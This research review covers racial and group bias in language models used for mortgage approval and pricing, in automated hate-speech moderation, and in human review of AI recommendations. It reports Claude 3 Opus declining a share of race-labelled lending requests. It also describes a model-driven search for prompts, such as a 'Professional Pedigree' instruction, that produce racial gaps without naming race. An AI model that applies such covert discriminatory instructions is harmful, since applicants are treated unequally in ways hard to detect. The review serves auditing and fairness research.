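*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models treat mortgage applicants equally. The researchers took 1,000 real US applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. For each version, GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve the loan and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

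The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants. It approved about 91% of applications overall, implying approval rates of roughly 95% for white applicants and 87% for Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is well above 80%, but Black applicants were nearly three times as likely to be refused. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce the chance of approval by the same amount.

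GPT-4 Turbo also suggested interest rates that were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher for Black applicants. The gaps were wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 47 basis points in rates. On an average loan of $334,000, an extra 47 basis points would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five approved them less often. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone, so its approval rates could not differ by race. Claude 3 Opus answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, sometimes responding instead that race should not affect lending. A lender that relied on it would have to process a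 much larger share of Black applicants' files than white applicants' files another way.

Lenders would rarely give a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also replaced the race label with names that most people perceive as Black or white. The gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in rates. When they varied only the city, applications from the city with the highest share of Black residents in each state received rates 6 basis points higher than those from the city with the lowest share. The difference in approvals was not statistically significant.

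Bowen and colleagues then tested whether the higher interest rates could reflect real risk, using 1,000 approved loans with known credit scores and repayment records. After they adjusted for credit scores, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates were similar for Black and white borrowers when the prompt left out race, but 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers when it included race. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, so the researchers conclude that the extra charge probably would not maximise a lender's profit. But the repayment estimate is imprecise, and a difference of several percentage points in either direction remains plausible.

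Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also found gaps in interest rates when they tested five other models from mid-2024 on 197 invented mortgage applicants with realistic finances. The models charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points more when the application stated race. When it instead named a university, they charged graduates of historically Black Howard University 1 to 16 basis points more than graduates of Brigham Young University. The two universities also differ in religion, so race may not explain the whole gap.

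Given only a credit score and race, one of the models, Command R, offered Black applicants rates 97 basis points lower, but when it also had income, debts and loan details, it offered them rates 23 basis points higher.

### Why later tests disagree

Two later studies changed only the applicant's name. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B showed no bias either. In the lending part of their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable effect of names in five models from 2026.

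These results suggest that a name alone now has little effect on approvals. But neither study covered interest rates, where all eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested had shown a gap.

Changing the neighbourhood produced much larger differences. Agarwal and colleagues started with real applications that US lenders had refused, all for homes in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They paired each area with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan region and with a similar relative income. They then gave each model the same applicant twice, changing only the area's relative income and minority percentage. They tested four small models on 8,373 pairs.

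Agarwal and colleagues found that three of the four models refused applications more often when the home was in a minority area. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a version trained for finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 0.6 for Mistral 7B. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications when the home was in a Hispanic area and 34.0% when the same applicants' homes were in a white area.

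Llama 3.1 8B therefore passed the test with names but had a large gap in the test with neighbourhoods. A lender that relied on a name audit could miss this problem. However, the neighbourhood test may exaggerate the gap. The prompt stated the minority percentage outright and left out credit scores, which probably made the remaining details matter more. The models were also much smaller than those a lender would probably choose.

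Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for traces of race inside Gemma 3. They calculated the average difference between its internal numbers for Black and white names. They then had the model judge applications with white names that it had already approved, while shifting its internal numbers toward those for Black names by as much as 40 times that difference. Almost all of the approvals turned into refusals. The opposite shift had little effect on approved applications with Black names. In Qwen2.5, applications with Black names were more sensitive.

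This shows that information about race remains in the model and can affect its decisions, but nobody would apply such a push in ordinary use. A more practical risk is a badly worded instruction. The researchers had another model search for prompts that would create a racial gap without mentioning race. When one prompt told Gemma 3 to favour applicants with the right "Professional Pedigree", the model approved 15.6% of applicants with white names and 7.8% of those with Black names.

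### Does it help to tell a model to be fair?

When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 basis points to 14. Telling it to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Agarwal and colleagues had less success. They told the models to ignore the neighbourhood, or to act as a fair lending examiner who treats its influence as illegal. The table shows the average gap in refusals, in percentage points:

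| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama trained for finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The two studies used different models and different cues to race. Agarwal and colleagues also put their instructions in a format that the models had not been trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. Still, the results give lenders good reason to test an instruction on the model and data they use.

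### Where lenders use language models

Surveys show that AI is common in finance but rarely show how firms use language models. Bowen and colleagues cite surveys in which 75% to 80% of firms use some form of AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those lenders, 63% used other companies' systems for work such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. These figures include older kinds of AI, so they do not show how many lenders use a language model to recommend decisions.

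The available evidence suggests that few lenders use language models to make loan decisions. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reported that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions about new mortgages at the time of Bowen and colleagues' study. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf language models for underwriting. Tripathy and Buckmann write that language models are not normally used on their own to model credit risk, and that they usually predict less accurately than established methods when the data come in tables.

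*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala et al., 2025) tested ten language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. When the models received the data in a standard format without examples, none of them beat logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Rewriting the same data as ordinary sentences changed both the models' accuracy and the gap between men and women.

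Language models are better suited to text. Researchers have proposed using them to extract information from documents and pass it to a conventional credit model. The language model would not make the decision, but a biased summary of an applicant's employment history could still change their score.

A model that only drafts the reasons for a refusal could also treat people unequally. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B refused applications from minority and white areas at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among New York applicants whom it refused whether their home was listed in a Hispanic or a white area, it gave "other" as a reason 51.3% of the time for the Hispanic area and 7.7% for the white one. The finance version of Llama cited credit history more often in some minority areas, although the applications contained no credit history. An applicant can dispute a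 false claim about their credit record, but "other" doesn't tell them what to correct before they apply again.

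## Does automated content moderation treat groups unequally?

A platform that moderates posts can make two kinds of mistake, and the same group can suffer from both. It can remove a harmless post, which silences the author, or leave up an abusive one, which harms the people it attacks.

In 2019, researchers found that automated systems wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) five to six times as often as harmless tweets in English typical of white users. Recent language models still tend to rate AAE as more toxic. In controlled tests, these models wrongly flag harmless statements about different groups at similar rates. But some miss hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, and others are especially likely to flag abuse of Muslims.

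### How annotators' judgements reach a post

Automated moderation typically works in four steps:

1. People called annotators read posts and label them, for example as hateful, offensive or neither.
2. A program called a classifier learns to predict those labels from the text.
3. The classifier scores each new post. If the score is above a threshold, the platform removes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human moderator.
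4. Some authors appeal, and the platform restores some of the posts.

Many platforms buy the classifier from another company. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, note that the seller supplies only the scores, so the platform has to choose the threshold and what happens to posts that score above it. A platform can also skip the first two steps by giving its rules to a general-purpose language model and asking whether a post breaks them.

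Bias can enter at the first step, because annotators often don't know who wrote a post or to whom. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had online workers judge a sample of 1,351 tweets. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time if they had no information about dialect. That fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, though it can't show which answers were right.

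Annotators' explicit bias can also affect moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes later research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could remove Black users' posts while leaving up anti-Black abuse.

### Error rates in 2019

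A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of abusive posts that it misses. Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets and found these false-positive rates:

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
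| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The second classifier also made more mistakes in white users' favour. It passed 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, but only 87.5% of White-aligned ones. These figures imply that annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by flagging nearly all of them. The error rates are also calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If annotators wrongly labelled some harmless AAE tweets offensive, the real false-positive rate was probably higher.

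*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. One classifier labelled 17.3% of tweets in Black-aligned language offensive, compared with 6.5% in White-aligned language. Another, trained on tweets labelled by feminist and anti-racist activists, still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as White-aligned ones. These figures are flag rates, not error rates, because nobody had checked which of the tweets were abusive.

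### How the dialect label can distort the result

Both studies identified dialect with software that looks for words common in neighbourhoods with many Black or many white residents. Some of these words also raise a tweet's toxicity score, so the AAE group can have a high flag rate even if the classifier has learned nothing else about the dialect. For example, a variant of the n-word that many Black speakers use harmlessly appeared 15 times as often in the Black-aligned tweets.

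Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets that contained that word. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. The classifier that had flagged far more Black-aligned tweets as hate speech now flagged 57.8% of them and 64.5% of White-aligned ones. But other gaps remained. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, another classifier labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of White-aligned ones as hate speech.

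Dialect is an imperfect guide to race, since many Black Americans don't write in African American English (AAE). Sap and colleagues found that AAE tweets were more than twice as likely as white-aligned tweets to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". When they grouped tweets by users' self-reported race, Black users' tweets were 1.5 times as likely as white users' to be labeled "offensive". The dialect figure therefore overstates the average gap between Black and white users, though it may be quite accurate for people who write in AAE.

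### How a gap in error rates becomes a gap in removals

Suppose two groups, A and B, each write 10,000 posts, and 2% of each group's posts break the rules. Davidson and colleagues cite rates of 0.1% to 3% for different kinds of abuse on Twitter. The platform's classifier catches 80% of the violations in both groups but wrongly flags 1% of group A's harmless posts and 2% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
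|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 200 | 200 |
| Violations removed | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless posts removed | 98 | 196 |
| Share of removals that are wrongful | 38% | 55% |

Group B loses 38% more posts than group A, although both groups break the rules equally often. Anyone who looked only at removals would conclude that group B breaks them more often. Small error rates produce many wrongful removals here because harmless posts outnumber violations by 49 to 1.

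Appeals may not close the gap. If appeals restore half of the wrongly removed posts in each group, 49 from group A and 98 from group B stay down.

### When naming a group looks like hate

A classifier can also flag a neutral mention of a group as an attack on it. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2018 test in which Perspective, Google's free tool for scoring toxicity, gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" had often appeared as an insult in the tool's training data. Hartmann and colleagues found the same imbalance in another dataset, where annotators had applied the label "hate speech" to 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for minority groups.

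Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024 by swapping the group named in otherwise identical sentences. Naming gay people instead of the majority group raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but words for Latino people usually got lower scores than words for white people. Google's moderation service did especially badly on 400 statements about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of them, although half of the 400 were harmless.

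Older tools still make this error. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective flagged 595 machine-written texts about gay people, of which 508 were harmless, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". According to the paper, its choice of threshold may have contributed to the result.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Perspective is being phased out, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are replacing it with language models. Wang and Song (2026) ran the clearest test of whether these models treat groups alike, in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. In September 2026, they gave four models from Chinese companies 421 short statements, each in seven versions that named different groups. All four models were more than 95% accurate on the full set of test statements, averaged across hateful and harmless ones.

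Most gaps in false-positive rates between groups disappeared when the statements about each group had the same wording. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of all harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But the full set included reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, for only some groups. On statements with the same wording, the model's false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups, and the true difference could be close to zero.

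The gaps in missed abuse were more persistent. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4's explanations described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 statements about women that Wang and Song compared for Hy4, though a model's explanation may not reveal the real cause of its answer.

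Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce either gap. The definition left out immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants when the definition was included. Researchers found in 2021 that older classifiers missed abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models in the 2026 test, had no clear gap, so the problem is avoidable.

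Some systems make both kinds of mistake more often for the same group. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on 7,838 machine-written texts:

| Subject of the text | Hateful texts missed | Flagged texts that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| National origin | 17.3% | 6.6% |
| Disability | 18.8% | 10.6% |
| Race | 20.5% | 12.3% |
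| Gender | 22.7% | 7.6% |
| Sexuality | 27.0% | 15.6% |

The last column also depends on how many texts on each subject were hateful, so it is not a false-positive rate. Still, changing the threshold for texts about sexuality would reduce one problem and worsen the other. Reducing both would require a classifier that is more accurate on these texts.

Evidence on dialect is less direct. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts in AAE as more toxic than texts in standard American English. The average toxicity gap was 0.091, much smaller than the 0.774 gap in ratings of how professional the tone was. This fits the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found when they asked models to describe the writers of AAE tweets. But a small change in a rating may or may not push a post over a moderation threshold, so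 these results can't show whether the false-positive gap has narrowed since 2019.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen requests to image generators. Writing requests in some dialects changed the filters' decisions much more than adding a similar number of typing errors did, but Indian English had almost no effect. As in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar grammar alone doesn't explain these results.

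Nearly all this evidence concerns English. Hartmann and colleagues note that studies of other languages often find worse performance, and *Mod-Guide* (2026) notes a lack of research on how language models moderate non-English content about minorities, especially in poorer countries.

### Groups that models protect more

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thousands of human annotators. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median annotator did. Even after the researchers adjusted for each model's general strictness, all nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human ratings predicted. Most did the same for comments about Jewish people, but the models generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more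 capable models' ratings tended to be lower than predicted and the less capable models' ratings higher.

The models appear to give Muslims extra protection, but if the human annotators underestimated hatred of Muslims, the models may have corrected that error. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less.

Groups outside the usual legal categories get less protection. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same hateful sentences about 125 groups. The average hate score was 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation and 0.79 for race, but 0.58 for social class and 0.56 for education. Many definitions of hate speech cover only protected characteristics, so part of this gap may reflect those definitions rather than bias. Scores also varied between systems, with hateful sentences about Christians averaging 0.59 on Perspective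 and 0.97 on a moderation service from Mistral.

### Wrongful removals or unchecked abuse

A platform can reduce wrongful removals by raising its threshold for removing posts, but it will then miss more abuse. On a set of mostly indirect hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's Perspective flagged 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Google's other moderation service flagged 39.1% of harmless statements and missed 35.5% of hateful ones.

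In the example with two groups, suppose a higher threshold cuts group B's false-positive rate from 2% to 1% but lowers the share of violations caught from 80% to 60%. The platform wrongly removes 98 fewer of group B's posts, but leaves up 40 more violations from each group. If many of those violations attack members of group B, the change that spares the group's posts also exposes its members to more abuse.

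Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to moderate because the same word can express friendship or contempt. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems, most of them from 2024, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Annotators from the affected communities judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. WildGuard, a system designed to screen chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use. The systems agreed least with the annotators about the n-word, and most did no better than chance.

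When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The instruction therefore protected more harmless speech but also made abuse easier to miss. The Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group they target.

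A better classifier can ease the trade-off between catching toxic posts and wrongly flagging African American English (AAE). In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while relying less on signs of AAE. It produced substantially fewer false positives on AAE with little loss of overall performance.

People disagree about what a platform should remove, so even a model that copied its annotators' judgements perfectly would favour some users. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used 16,221 Americans' opinions on 102,463 comments to simulate moderation teams. In the simulations, moderation removed 22.5% of the toxicity that women perceived when men made up 10% of the team, but 12% when men made up 90%.

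The simulations show why a representative team of moderators may not protect everyone equally. Even when the team matched the US population, Black users got the smallest reduction in toxic comments of any racial group, because other moderators often kept comments that Black users found toxic. When a majority of five moderators decided each case, Black users remained less protected than white users until about 60% of the moderators were Black. The simulations leave out platforms' rules and classifiers, so they don't predict results on any real site.

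## Do human reviewers correct a biased model?

Applicants who worry about biased software often hear that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson, a researcher at the University of Washington, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject anyone without human review.

In experiments, people often follow a biased model, sometimes even after they notice its mistakes. Field studies are more encouraging. Danish recruiters contacted a fairer mix of men and women than their AI recommended, and American social workers made better decisions with a risk score than without one. Both groups also had information of their own.

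### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a model gives Donna's application a 6 and would have given the same application a 7 under Greg's name. To correct the score, the manager who checks it has to notice the error, disagree with the model, and have the time and authority to overrule it. Noticing may be the hardest part, because the manager never sees the 7 and a 6 looks reasonable for someone with a two-year gap in her employment. The bias becomes visible only when many applications are compared.

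Managers fail to correct some errors at each step of a review. If they notice half of the unfair scores, disagree with half of those and overrule the model in half of the cases where they disagree, they correct only one in eight. If a company reads only the model's top 20 applications out of 200, managers also can't correct unfair scores among the other 180.

People may also trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call over-reliance, and better advice can make this worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a higher-quality one. Dell'Acqua compared this to falling asleep at the wheel.

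### How people chose candidates with a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested human review with 528 people recruited online in the United States. The experiment covered eight well-paid occupations, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

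Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to give two places to one group and one to the other, which revealed a preference. Participants did the task four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI and set its moderate bias to match that of three search models that favoured white names. They also tested the reverse preference. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

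The table shows how often the AI favoured the white candidates, and the estimated chance that participants gave them two of the three places:

| AI recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
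| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its own. When it was severely biased, they followed it slightly less closely, but still favoured its preferred group about 85% to 90% of the time. They followed the AI whichever group it favoured, so a shared prejudice against one group can't explain the results.

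A figure of 90% does not mean that white candidates got 90% of the interviews, because the other group always got at least one place. For well-paid jobs, the figures imply that without AI, every candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI moderately favoured white candidates, the chances were about 88% for each white candidate and 63% for each of the others. The others' rate was 71% of the white candidates' rate, below the four-fifths threshold. With severe bias, the chances were 95% and 55%.

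The experiment's estimates are too rough to establish that people had no racial preference when they worked alone. For low-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 41.4% of the time without AI and 53.7% of the time with neutral AI, but even this 12-point difference was not statistically significant.

Participants who called the AI's advice unimportant still followed it in some cases. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar stereotypes are easier to recognise. If so, reviewers may be least prepared for a model with unusual preferences.

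### Does taking an IAT first help?

Some participants took an IAT about race and status before they chose candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first made less stereotyped choices. For well-paid jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13.0% higher and their preference for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. For low-paid jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower. The University of Washington summarised this as a 13% drop in bias and suggested that companies could include such tests in training.

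The evidence for that advice is weak. Task order had a statistically significant effect on how participants treated the two kinds of job, but none of the comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant on its own. The figure also measures how far choices moved away from stereotypes, not how far people stopped following the AI. For example, a participant who chose more Black candidates because of the IAT would move closer to the recommendations of an AI that already favoured them.

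Participants' IAT scores did not help predict their choices, so the benefit, if it is real, may come from thinking about stereotypes rather than from learning one's own score. Taking a race test just before a hiring task could also have revealed to participants what the researchers were studying. The experiment lasted about 25 minutes, too short to show whether the effect would last until the next day.

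### Mistakes that people keep after the AI is gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the right diagnosis for most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Most people could classify these samples correctly on their own.

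In the first experiment, students with the AI misdiagnosed an average of 2.21 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.69 for students without it. Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people online, had a second stage in which some participants lost or gained the AI. The table shows the error rates on the misleading samples:

| Experiment | Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
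| Second | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second | No AI in either stage | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they later worked without it. They also tended to apply the mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never diagnosed. Practising alone first did not clearly protect people from the AI's influence. Those who did so performed well until they began using the AI, then made as many errors as the other participants.

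Many participants followed the AI although they knew it was fallible. In the third experiment, 80.7% said they had noticed errors in its advice. But the groups with the AI still classified nearly two-thirds of the misleading samples correctly, so human review removed many of the errors but not all. The task had nothing to do with social groups, and participants had no prior beliefs about the cells.

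*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied how people's judgements change as they work with a biased AI. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. An AI trained on slightly biased human answers called 65% of new sets "more sad". Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

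Participants changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, but in only 11.3% of the cases where another person did. Those who worked with the AI also became more biased in the answers they gave before seeing its answer to each set of faces. They called 49.9% of the sets "more sad" before working with the AI and 61.4% in the last of six rounds with it. People who saw other people's answers showed no such increase.

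The label "AI" accounted for part of the effect. Participants changed their minds in 16.8% of disagreements when the researchers presented the AI's answers as another person's, and in 31.8% when the researchers presented a person's answers as the AI's.

Another of their experiments used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from six faces, before and after seeing some of these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time. They chose a white man in 32.4% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no significant change.

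Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these changes last. They also found that, in a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A recruiter could therefore learn from an accurate model as well as from a biased one.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

Students and online volunteers may defer to an AI because they know little about the task. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each pair for a job or a loan, and earned more if that applicant did well on an arithmetic test or repaid more money. The applicants were real people who had already completed these tasks.

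Some of the professionals worked alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how sex and nationality affected each applicant's grade.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their review did not prevent discrimination. They had been warned, so failure to notice the bias does not fully explain this. Money may also have played a part, because the generic AI predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' checks (91.3% for hiring, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI), which gave people who wanted to earn more a reason to follow it.

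The fair AI reduced sex bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian professionals preferred applicants of their own nationality, and some overruled the fair AI to favor them. Human reviewers can therefore reintroduce a bias that developers have removed. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

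In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A manager who thinks Donna deserves a 7 may still leave the 6 if nobody has told them that changing it is part of the job.

### When people and models did better together

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, gives its recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates for each job. They can look through the list and then search the CV database themselves, or skip the list and only search. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works for Jobindex, analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each approach, they divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates:

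| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who first looked at the AI's list | 0.854 |

The first figure is hypothetical because it assumes that Jobindex contacted the AI's top candidates automatically. In the jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates recruiters contacted from the list and 0.876 among those they then found by searching. So recruiters improved on the AI's choices, and the largest gain came from their own search.

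The recruiters could not see names, photos or sex, so they could hardly have corrected the balance by counting the women on the list. More likely, they judged the candidates on other information and found people whom the AI had ranked too low. Human review may reduce a bias that nobody has noticed, if the reviewer does more than approve the AI's score.

The advantage of the combined approach over recruiters alone is less certain. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the sector or how hard the job was to fill. The AI's choices were slightly fairer in the jobs where recruiters used it, so the type of job could explain part of the difference. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole CV database, without adjusting for who was qualified for each job.

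Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided self-selection by running a randomised trial in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult an algorithm that scored each child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20, but they were free to ignore it.

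Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated about the same share of families overall. Without the score, they investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors. With it, they investigated low-risk Black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-risk children, and the researchers found no clear increase in harm. Only 4% of the children in the sample were Black, which makes this result less certain.

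The social workers considered more than the algorithm's score. They had details of the latest allegation that the algorithm lacked, and they discussed each case as a group. The tool improved fairness more in larger teams. Notes from the meetings suggest that it let workers think about what had changed in a family instead of searching through its history. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the algorithm would also outperform the algorithm alone, but they could not test this directly because the law barred the agency from letting the algorithm decide.

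*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on an earlier tool of this kind, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool's decisions were racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overruling its errors.

### Can warnings and better information help?

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated their tissue experiment with simple warnings. People copied the AI's bias less when they read that 20% of its advice was wrong than when they read that 80% was correct, although both statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who received the warning and the AI's advice still made more mistakes than those who worked without AI.

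A reviewer may need to know which way a model is biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) asked non-experts to make parole decisions in a laboratory, showed some of them a chart of the AI's overall bias along with its recommendation, and concluded that such explanations make decisions fairer. The professionals in Italy and Germany had similar information but still followed the biased AI, so the benefit may depend on what people want from the decision. Vicente and Matute also cite a meta-analysis in which explaining an AI's reasoning made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

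Another approach is to send reviewers the cases where bias is most likely. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by an estimate of how much bias had affected each one. The top 5% contained 55% of the applicants harmed by bias, compared with 6% in a random sample of the same size. If a company had 10,000 decisions and 200 harmed applicants, a reviewer who read the top 500 files would see 110 of those applicants, instead of 12 in a random sample. The reviewer would still have to disagree with the model and overrule it.

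### How far the experiments apply to real hiring

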